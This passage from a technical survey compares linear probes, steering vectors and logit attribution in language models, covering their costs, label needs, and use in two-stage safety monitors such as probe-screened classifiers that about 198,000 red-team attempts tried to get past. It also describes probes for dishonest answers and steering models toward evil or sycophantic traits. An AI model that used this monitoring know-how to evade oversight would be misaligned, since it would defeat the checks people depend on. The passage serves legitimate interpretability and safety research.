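A more general way to predict a push's effect is to calculate how it passes through all the later layers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They represented each concept by a list of words that express it. To a first approximation, a small push $v$ changes the total probability of those words by

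$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures whether the push changes the relative scores of words at all. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the probability $q$ that the concept's words already have. Because $r$ contains only ones and zeros, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is one half, about 0.1 when $q$ is 1% and 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01%. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others, and can be negative. (A word with a probability of 0.4 is close to its most responsive, which is another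 reason to doubt Billa's explanation of the gender result.)

In steering experiments on ordinary web text, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept.

Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space. The later layers were sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the number of coordinates, and these directions changed from one text to another. Mean differences had about 26% more capacity than trained probes. This fits the two-coordinate example, where the probe gives weight to a coordinate that doesn't affect the later layers.

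The best direction for promoting a concept also varied from text to text. Shafran and Geva computed it separately for different texts, and in most of the models two such directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. This may partly explain why a fixed steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs.

The effect of steering also depends on the position in the text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the steering vector for green had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". By the first-order calculation, a push at "green" would raise the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as a push at the final position.

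#### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva used the capacity measurements to build what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the output's sensitivity over many texts and kept the 128 directions with the greatest effect. They then trained an ordinary linear probe and, after every training step, removed any part of its weights outside those directions. In the two-coordinate example, this would delete the second coordinate and turn the Fisher direction into the mean difference.

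| Model | Median steering improvement over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

The steering score combines how strongly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. The restriction lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

However, causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which needs no Jacobians, so these results give little reason to prefer them for steering alone. The unrestricted probe was also slightly better at detection. Causal probes are therefore mainly of interest to someone who wants a single direction for both detection and steering.

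### Encoding a concept and stating it

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* examines whether the parts of the model that make a concept detectable are the same parts that produce the model's answer. Its method, concept-targeted attribution, traces a probe's score instead of a word's score.

The method uses transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward blocks with few active features. For each prompt, the researchers built one graph of the features that contributed to the probe's score and another of those that contributed to the next word. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

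| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features the probe relied on lowered the toxicity score by 60% but never changed the model's next word. The toxicity score barely moved when the features behind the next word were removed, although that word changed every time. A model can therefore represent a text's toxicity through features that have little effect on the word it writes next.

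But the two circuits share a core, and removing it hurt both detection and steering. For truthfulness, the core mattered far more to the probe's score than the features outside it. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's own features left the truthfulness score unchanged, so the result did not replicate for that concept.

The design also makes a clean separation more likely. The researchers chose the word-only features because they supported the current next word, so it is unsurprising that removing them changed that word. The test also covers only one word, but a toxicity signal that does not change the next word could still influence the model's tone or a refusal several words later. The result explains how a probe and direct logit attribution can highlight different components in the same prompt, but it does not show that the concept has no influence on the answer as a whole.

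### Moving directions between models

Probing and steering also differ when researchers transfer a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker ran two models on the same neutral texts and fitted a linear map from each model's activations to the other's. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes through the forward map. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it has to go through the transpose of the reverse map:

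$$v_B = M_{A\to B}\,v_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A.$$

Suppose the probe and the steering vector for a concept in model A are both (0.8, −0.6), and model B stores the same two coordinates but with the second ten times as large. The steering vector in B is then (0.8, −6), because the same change is ten times as large in the second coordinate. The probe in B is (0.8, −0.06), because a tenth of the weight on that coordinate now gives the same score.

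Probes moved into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, which is the wrong rule for probes, kept at most 17% of their advantage over chance.

With the correct rule, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance of the target model's own probe, and transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the probes' lead is an artefact of AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker used the separation between the classes instead, probes kept 65% to 79% and had the larger share in only 9 of the 12 comparisons. The comparisons cover only three models, and the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the transferred steering vectors.

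A vector transferred from another model can steer the target model even if it doesn't resemble the target's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker moved two sentiment vectors into Gemma that had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, yet they had about 70% of that vector's steering effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports selective steering with transferred emotion vectors whose similarity to the target's own was only 0.18 to 0.29.

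The two transfer rules coincide for rotations, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) transferred Jacobian-lens vectors, each of which is the direction that most promotes one word. They fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors steered 92% as well as vectors transferred with the best unrestricted linear map. In a separate test, they took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen3-VL-2B then labelled a photographed dog as an elephant.

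The 92% figure compares two ways of transferring a vector, so it does not measure how much is lost by transferring a vector instead of building it in the target model. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that this loss is 5.6 points on a measure of steering faithfulness when the vector is transferred by a rotation, averaged over several layers of a Llama model.

Averages can also hide failures in individual cases. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests vectors that make a model reply in another language, after transferring them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own vector, but for others it had almost no effect.

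### Reading disagreements among the methods

When a probe, a steering vector and direct logit attribution give different results for a concept, the pattern of results suggests what to test next. Matching results can also mislead, because all three methods can follow the same wrong label. For example, Marks and Tegmark's direction for plausible text also steered judgements of truth. Each pattern in the table has more than one possible cause, and the second column gives the one to check first.

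| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is accurate and its direction steers weakly, but the mean difference steers well | The probe uses coordinates that cancel noise and have little effect on the output | Steer with the mean difference, or limit the probe to directions with an effect |
| The probe is accurate, but neither direction steers | The layer is wrong for steering, or the concept is a by-product that the model does not use | Steer at other layers, then remove the concept and measure what changes |
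| The probe is accurate, but the mean difference steers the wrong way | The examples contrast two kinds of input instead of two behaviours | Rebuild the vector from examples with and without the behaviour |
| The mean difference separates the classes poorly but steers well | Variation unrelated to the concept swamps the score | Fit a probe that corrects for the covariance |
| The vector steers well, but multiplying it by the unembedding does not favour the expected words | Later layers convert the push into the behaviour | Use the Jacobian lens, or patch the later components |
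| The logit lens finds the right word, but the vector does not promote it | The vector does not point towards that word | Check the word's rank when one multiplies the vector by the unembedding |
| A component has a large direct effect, but changing its output matters little | Later components cancel its contribution or compensate for the change | Patch it on prompts with different correct answers and track the later components |
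| Attribution gives different components for the probe's score and for the answer | The model encodes the concept and chooses the next word through partly separate circuits | Remove each set, and random sets of equal size, and measure effects on longer answers |

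## What each method costs in computation, labels and testing

Probes, steering vectors and direct logit attribution add almost no computation to running a model, but someone also has to build the tool, label data for it and check that it works. For steering, the checks can take hundreds of times as much computation as building the vector.

### The forward pass as a unit

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds more operations per token as the text gets longer. This adds about 7% to the total for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 4,000 tokens, according to the formulas in McKenzie and colleagues' *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and little for short texts.

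The examples below use a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and activations of 4,096 coordinates. It needs about 14 billion operations per token.

In a model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, a linear probe at one layer takes about 8,192 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each coordinate. The model's own forward pass takes about 1.7 million times as many. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token. A probe that reads all 32 layers takes about 262,000 operations, or 0.002% of the forward pass.

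These figures apply when the model is already processing the text. Probing any other text also requires a full forward pass.

Building a probe requires running the model once on each labelled text. For a thousand texts of 200 tokens each, this takes 2.8 quadrillion operations, or 28 seconds on a graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Storing the activations of one layer at 16 bits per number takes 1.6 gigabytes, and storing all 32 layers takes 52 gigabytes. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, and training their probes took up to two hours on one processor. Computing for their whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and the language models they fine-tuned for comparison.

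### Attribution and patching

Direct logit attribution needs no training and only one forward pass. In the example model, computing the direct effects of the 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward blocks then takes about 9 million operations. Most software sums the outputs of a layer's heads before adding them to the residual stream, so separating them takes another 1.1 billion operations at the final position. On a 20-token prompt, these two steps add 0.4% to the computation in the forward pass.

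Checking the result by activation patching takes much more computation, with two ordinary runs and one patched run per component, or 1,058 forward passes in total. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one to two forward passes, depending on whether the software computes gradients for the weights, so the total is equivalent to three to four forward passes.

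At 100 trillion operations per second, the 1,058 passes take about three seconds for one pair of prompts. Testing every head and block of a 7-billion-parameter model exactly is therefore practical for a few hundred pairs.

Attribution patching becomes necessary with smaller components or larger models. If each feed-forward block has 11,008 neurons, as in Llama-7B, patching every neuron at each of 20 positions takes about 7 million runs, or five and a half hours for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching still takes three to four passes. *AtP** (2024), which develops the method further, puts the number of components in the largest models at billions or more.

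Attribution patching's errors can be corrected while keeping some of the computation it saves. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a large part that depends on the curvature of the output score and a smaller remainder. A Hessian-vector product, which measures how the gradient changes along the patch, gives the large part. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact patches instead. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts was strongly correlated with its error on another. A few exact patches on the worst components can therefore remove most of the error.

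### What the logit lens adds to a pass

Billa uses the logit lens to choose a steering layer and estimates that applying it at every layer adds about 10% to a forward pass. Steering at each layer in turn takes one pass per layer, so he concludes that the lens needs about one-thirtieth of the computation for a 32-layer model.

Whether 10% is right depends on the vocabulary and the length of the prompt. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, $d$ coordinates, $L$ layers, $N$ parameters and a prompt of $T$ tokens, the lens adds the fraction

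$$\frac{2VdL}{2NT} = \frac{VdL}{NT}.$$

For the example model, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a six-token prompt, the lens adds 10% to the computation of the forward pass. But Billa ran most of his experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, 26 layers, 2,304 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 256,000. On that model, the lens takes about as much computation as the forward pass for a prompt as short as "Paris is the capital of". The overhead falls to 10% only when the prompt reaches about 60 tokens.

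The lens still takes much less computation than trying every layer, about a thirteenth as much on Gemma-2-2B. But all of these passes are short, and the answers are single words, which can be scored without a judge. Billa's main experiments took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Is steering cheaper than a prompt?

The obvious alternative to a steering vector is an instruction in the prompt. Zhengxuan Wu argues in *On representation steering* (2025) that using less memory and computation is a poor reason to prefer the vector. A model stores keys and values for every token in its context, and its attention heads use them to generate each new token. A 100-token instruction adds 100 entries to this store and a little work for every new token. Wu argues that this addition is negligible when the context already has thousands of tokens.

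His formulas underestimate the computation that both the model and the instruction require. He sets the keys and values to a width of 64 each per layer, but in the example model each is 4,096 wide across 32 heads. He also leaves the feed-forward blocks out of his count of operations for a pass, and gets 2 billion per token instead of 14 billion. The percentages in his table don't follow exactly from his formula either.

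With full widths, attending to one earlier token takes four operations per coordinate in each layer, or 524,288 altogether. A 100-token instruction therefore adds about 52 million operations for each new token. The table shows this added computation as a share of the total.

| Tokens in context | Share of computation, Wu's table | Share of computation, recalculated | Share of stored keys and values |
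|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.39% | 0.37% | 20% |
| 4,096 | 0.06% | 0.32% | 2.4% |
| 16,384 | 0.016% | 0.23% | 0.6% |

The instruction's share of computation falls much more slowly than you would expect from Wu's table, because attention takes up more of the total as the context grows. The share is still well below 1%. Adding a steering vector takes less than 0.0001% of the computation, but few people would notice the difference in price.

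At 16 bits per number, the keys and values for the 100 tokens take up 52 megabytes of memory, and the vector takes up 8 kilobytes. The model's weights take up 14 gigabytes, so neither determines what hardware is needed. Many newer models share keys and values between attention heads, which often cuts the 52 megabytes to a quarter or less.

Wu counts only the computation for generating new tokens and leaves out the computation for reading the instruction. Reading a 100-token instruction takes 1.4 trillion operations, which adds 17% to a short exchange with a 100-token question and a 500-token answer. A provider who uses the same instruction in every conversation can avoid most of this computation by storing the instruction's keys and values once. This doesn't work if the instruction changes with every request.

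So Wu's conclusion holds for long contexts and fixed instructions, but is weaker for short exchanges with changing ones. It is stronger once setup work is counted, because a prompt needs no contrasting examples or search for a layer, and Wu notes that vectors take extra effort to integrate into a system. The next section covers how well each method controls the model.

### How many labels a probe needs

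The behaviour a developer most wants to detect may be very rare, leaving thousands of ordinary examples and only a few positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. They compared adding an equal number of negative examples with adding all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

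Using all the negative examples raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was at most 0.007. Extra negatives therefore help most when positives are scarcest, and they are easy to collect from ordinary traffic.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam messages based on the few real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing them ten or twenty times made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated messages were very similar to one another.

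Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as the researchers acknowledge, so rarer and subtler kinds of misbehaviour may need more examples. The small numbers also apply only to training. To measure the probes' performance, the researchers used many more positive examples, which a developer with only three real cases would not have. If a probe catches three out of three new cases, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 for the developer to be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases.

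#### Kinds of example

When real examples are scarce, developers usually have a language model write the training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how many such examples a probe needs for each of three concepts. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 conversations from four generators and tested them on 14 other datasets. He considered a probe's performance to have levelled off once doubling the data raised AUROC by no more than 0.01.

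| Concept | Examples until performance levels off | Examples for half the gain (median) | AUROC on kinds of example not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 110–170 | 22 | 0.98 |
| The reply could harm someone | 110–350 for three of four generators | 22 | 0.86 |
| The reply follows the user's instruction | 350 or more | 164 | 0.80 |

The third concept, disobeying an instruction, includes several kinds of behaviour, such as refusing without reason, contradicting a supplied document or adding invented details. Each kind alone is not much harder to learn than the other two concepts, since probes reached half of their gain with about 11 examples, compared with 7. But a probe trained to recognise unjustified refusals learns little about invented details, so the training set has to include every kind. For high-stakes situations, one kind of example covers most of the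 others.

The last column of the table shows how well a probe trained on one kind of generated example scores on the rest. Anyone can run this test before building a large dataset. If the score is high, more examples of any kind will probably do, but if it is low, it is probably worth listing the kinds and generating some of each.

Such a list matters more than the choice of generator. Probes averaged an AUROC of just 0.71 with 590 examples when the generator received only a definition of instruction following and one contrasting example.

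Checkervarty's label counts omit the 290 to 1,908 separate real examples per concept that he used to decide when to stop training each probe. A developer without these examples would have to decide when to stop some other way, perhaps with worse results.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will operate can also help more than many synthetic ones. McKenzie and colleagues started with about 8,000 synthetic examples, which took three hours to generate. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test settings improved the probe, and adding more made it outperform a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

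#### Labels for the other two methods

Steering vectors need pairs of contrasting examples, which the model can generate under two opposite instructions. Studies typically use 100 to 500 pairs. Direct logit attribution doesn't need labels of this kind, only prompts for which the researcher knows which two words to compare.

### Prompted probing

A developer with few labels can compensate by using more computation. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o. They gave the model a passage followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the answer. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token.

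Prompted probes generally needed fewer labels than ordinary ones in tests for harassment, violence, false answers and film-review sentiment. The gap was widest with little training data. Comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" requires no labels, and Tillman and Mossing found it to be a strong baseline.

The price is that the model must read the passage again. Suppose a monitor checks for $N$ categories in a text of $T$ tokens, with a question of $q$ tokens for each category. If the question comes before the text, the model has to reread the text for every category, because each activation depends on the tokens before it. If the question comes only at the end, one reading of the text serves all categories:

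$$\text{question first: } N(T+q), \qquad \text{question last: } T+Nq.$$

For ten categories, a 1,000-token conversation and 30-token questions, the model must process 10,300 tokens if each question comes before the conversation, but 1,300 if the questions come after it. Putting the question last was almost as accurate in Tillman and Mossing's tests. Processing those 1,300 tokens takes 18 trillion operations in the example model, still more than the 14 trillion that the original conversation took. Ten ordinary probes would need 82 million operations.

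Part of this computation was needed because Tillman and Mossing converted each conversation to plain text before asking about it, so they could not reuse the activations from the original run. Keeping the format and adding the question at the end would avoid most of the extra processing. McKenzie and colleagues mention this possibility for prompted monitors but don't know how much it would reduce accuracy.

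Training a sparse autoencoder moves the computation to an earlier stage. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on activations from 136 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on another 7.7 billion. Running the example model on 136 billion tokens would take 680,000 times as much computation as collecting activations for the thousand-text probe above. A developer trains the autoencoder once per model and can then use it for many concepts. Tillman and Mossing recommend it when labels are plentiful but computation during monitoring is limited.

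### Two-stage monitors

A two-stage monitor runs a probe on all traffic and sends only what the probe flags to a larger model. Its cost per token is

$$c_{\text{probe}} + f\,c_{\text{model}},$$

where $f$ is the share of traffic that goes to the second stage. With an 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, $c_{\text{model}}$ is 16 billion operations and $c_{\text{probe}}$ is a few thousand, so the cost depends almost entirely on $f$. Kramár and colleagues, who built the Gemini probes, describe such a system as costing little more than the probe. That is true only by comparison with the large model, since at $f$ = 5% the second stage still costs about 100,000 times as much as the probe.

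A false alarm then leads only to a second check. The probe in the earlier example, which caught 80 of 100 real cases with a 1% false-positive rate, would send 1% of the traffic to the large model, which would use 99% less computation than if it checked everything. The 20 cases the probe missed would never reach the large model.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations about which their probe was least certain to a second model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second model, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as using Llama alone on all of them and took two fifths of the computation. Overall, they report matching performance with a third to a half of the computation. But half of their test data was high-stakes, so these figures are weak evidence about traffic in which such cases are rare.

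Anthropic has published costs for a much larger system. Its Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions and set the cost of the previous generation at 100:

- separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output: 100
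- one classifier that reads the whole exchange: 150
- a smaller model that screens everything, followed by a larger classifier: 27.8
- a linear probe that screens everything, followed by a larger classifier: 3.5

The last step saves compute because the probe uses almost none and passes on fewer exchanges. Suppose the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it reads. In the third version, a model about a third as large read every exchange and passed on about 10%, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of it in the first stage. The probe passes on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Much of the larger fall from 150 to 27.8 came from other improvements, since an updated and better optimised classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three.

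Anthropic's summary of the work, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation. The earlier system added 23%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which is consistent with the reported figure.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 377,000 operations per token. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers with 5,376 coordinates each, which would take 667,000 operations. Both figures are less than 0.01% of the 8 billion operations per token that a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes.

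Testing the system took far more effort than running the probe. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to get past the final version. At least part of such a test has to be repeated when the model or the probe changes, and using fewer operations per token doesn't reduce that work.

### Searching for a steering vector that works

Building a steering vector from 300 pairs of texts takes 600 forward passes, or about eight seconds on the processor from the earlier example if each text is 100 tokens long. The researcher then has to find a layer and a strength at which the vector works.

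In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried every combination of 22 layers and five strengths for each of five behaviours, which took 110 steered runs per behaviour. A run on multiple-choice questions takes little computation because the model only has to pick a letter. With 50 questions of 100 tokens each, all 110 runs take little more than a minute.

Free text is much more expensive, because the model has to write an answer to every test question at every setting and another model has to judge it. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used a search that picks each new setting in the light of earlier results, with 50 settings per search and a set of 100 test questions. For the example model, such a search might cost the following, assuming 250 tokens per question and answer and a 70-billion-parameter judge that reads 500 tokens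 each time:

| Step | Tokens | Operations | Time at 100 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the vector from 300 pairs | 60,000 | 0.8 quadrillion | 8 seconds |
| Write 5,000 answers | 1.25 million | 17.5 quadrillion | 3 minutes |
| Judge 5,000 answers | 2.5 million | 350 quadrillion | 58 minutes |

The search takes over 400 times as much computation as finding the vector, and the judge accounts for 95% of it. Running times are longer than the amount of computation suggests, because a model that writes one token at a time seldom uses the processor fully. A smaller judge would reduce the computation, but a less accurate one might choose the wrong setting. Measuring side effects requires more computation. Ong and colleagues, for instance, had every answer scored on 67 behaviours.

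Larger models require still more computation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* covers all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Testing every layer at seven steering strengths on 40 prompts would require generating 22,400 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each. The paper recommends focusing on the middle layers and using a small test set, since scores differ much more between layers than they vary by chance.

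#### Narrowing the search

The activations used to build the vector can also help choose the layer. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by $d'$, which measures how well the vector separates its training examples. This ranking requires no further passes through the model. Trying all five strengths at the best-ranked layer took five runs and gave a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search. Trying them at the three best-ranked layers took 15 runs and gave 97%. When the model wrote free text, the three best-ranked layers gave a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

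The medians don't show some large drops in accuracy. Steering Gemma-2-9B-IT towards hallucination reached 76% accuracy with the three best-ranked layers and 96% with the full search. Each multiple-choice test set had only 50 questions, so one question changes accuracy by two percentage points.

Robertson and colleagues ranked layers by how closely the differences between contrasting examples agree in direction at the end of the prompt. Searching only the 15 top-ranked layers reduced the number of settings they had to try to reach 95% of the best result by 40% on average. For concepts whose difference changed direction from question to question, searches took longer and the best result was worse.

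Some argue that many reported failures of steering come from too little searching, because studies often test every concept at one fixed layer and strength. This is plausible for concepts that can be steered only within a narrow range of settings. But someone whose fixed budget doesn't cover the search still ends up without a usable vector, so a fair comparison with prompting has to include the work of searching.

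### The three methods compared

The table uses the 7-billion-parameter example. The numbers of test examples are for a probe that makes no mistakes on them, so real tests usually need more.

| Cost | Linear probe | Steering vector | Direct logit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | One pass per labelled text, then a short fit | Two passes per pair of examples, then an average | None |
| Running | About 8,000 operations per token | About 4,000 operations per token | One pass per prompt, plus about 1 billion operations |
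| Labels | From about 100 examples to several hundred or more, depending on how many kinds the concept covers | About 100 to 500 contrasting pairs, which a model can write | Two words to compare for each prompt |
| Checking | At least 29 positive examples to show 90% detection and 299 negative ones to show 1% false alarms, from realistic traffic | 5 to 110 or more settings, each with answers to write and judge, plus tests for side effects | 1,058 passes per pair of prompts for exact patching, or three to four for estimates |
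| Usual main expense | Labels and realistic tests | Searching and judging | Causal checks |

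## How the three methods fare against prompting, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe or a mean difference detects an already labelled concept about as well as any method researchers have compared it with. Steering a model with a plain mean difference works much worse than putting an instruction in the prompt, and the vectors that match prompting need more training. The benchmarks used for these comparisons omit direct logit attribution because it neither classifies nor changes text, but one includes the logit lens, a closely related method.

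### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a researcher wants a chat model to mention apple trees in its answers, and could use a prompt, a steering vector or fine-tuning. A fair comparison uses the same concept and the same examples for every method. It also tunes the strength of each steering vector, using questions that don't count towards the final score. Without tuning, a good vector can look useless because it was too weak to have an effect or strong enough to ruin the text.

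The score has to reflect both the concept and the quality of the answer. The most widely used benchmark, AxBench, has a language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), how fluent it is ($f$) and how well it follows the user's instruction ($i$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/i},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions apple trees gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. So does an answer that repeats "apple tree" forty times. A fluent, relevant answer that mentions apple trees awkwardly gets 1.5.

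### How a sparse autoencoder works

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are also the main rival to the simple methods. A sparse autoencoder is a network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

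The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature, so the network learns to represent each activation with a few features. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. After training, a language model typically reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description of the feature, such as "terms related to apple trees". The website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions.

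Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an autoencoder as a large set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Steering with a feature is also close to ordinary steering. They set the feature's activation $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

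$$x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's column in the decoder. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on how active the feature already is. The main difference from contrastive steering is that the direction comes from a dictionary instead of from labelled examples.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. Each layer has its own list of 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training answers that contain it and 72 that do not. The steering test uses ten new instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to compute the score.

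Detection scores in the table are averages over all four layers, while steering scores are for layer 20 of each model. The table includes full fine-tuning; LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning; LoReFT, which learns small edits to the activations at several layers; and ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
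|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.71 | – |
| LoReFT | – | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
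| Word counts | 0.91 | – | – |

The mean difference and the linear probe are among the best methods for detecting a concept, slightly ahead of asking a model whether the concept is present. They are far behind prompting at steering. If every answer scored either 0 or 2, a score of 0.32 would mean that 16% of answers succeeded, compared with 54% for prompting.

The probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers two to three times as well as the probe. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness, and AxBench extends the result to hundreds of concepts.

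The two autoencoder rows differ in how the feature is chosen. Choosing it by its published label gives a detection score of 0.70, while choosing the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples gives 0.92. Poor labels therefore explain most of the weak detection, but they don't explain the weak steering, because the features that detect better steer no better.

### What the concepts favour

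The 500 concepts for each layer are the labels of autoencoder features found at that layer. Autoencoders seem to benefit from this because each concept comes with a feature that is supposed to represent it, but they are also the only method that suffers when a label is wrong. The other methods are trained on examples written to fit the label, the prompt follows the label, and the judge grades the answer against it.

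AxBench acknowledges that its labels also tend to describe particular words and phrases more than broad behaviours. This makes detection easy enough that a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.91. A high score on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect something like deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

Fixing the layer in advance may lower the mean difference's scores. In both models it scored higher at the earlier of the two layers, with 0.30 against 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.32 against 0.16 in the larger one. Searching all layers might raise these scores, but its best score on the 9B model would have to more than triple to match prompting.

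The mean difference also fell far behind prompting in a test unrelated to autoencoder labels. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. A judge then scored how strongly the text showed each trait, giving 29 to 35 out of 100 to text steered with the mean difference and 72 to 96 to prompted text.

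### Lenses, probes and steering vectors in one framework

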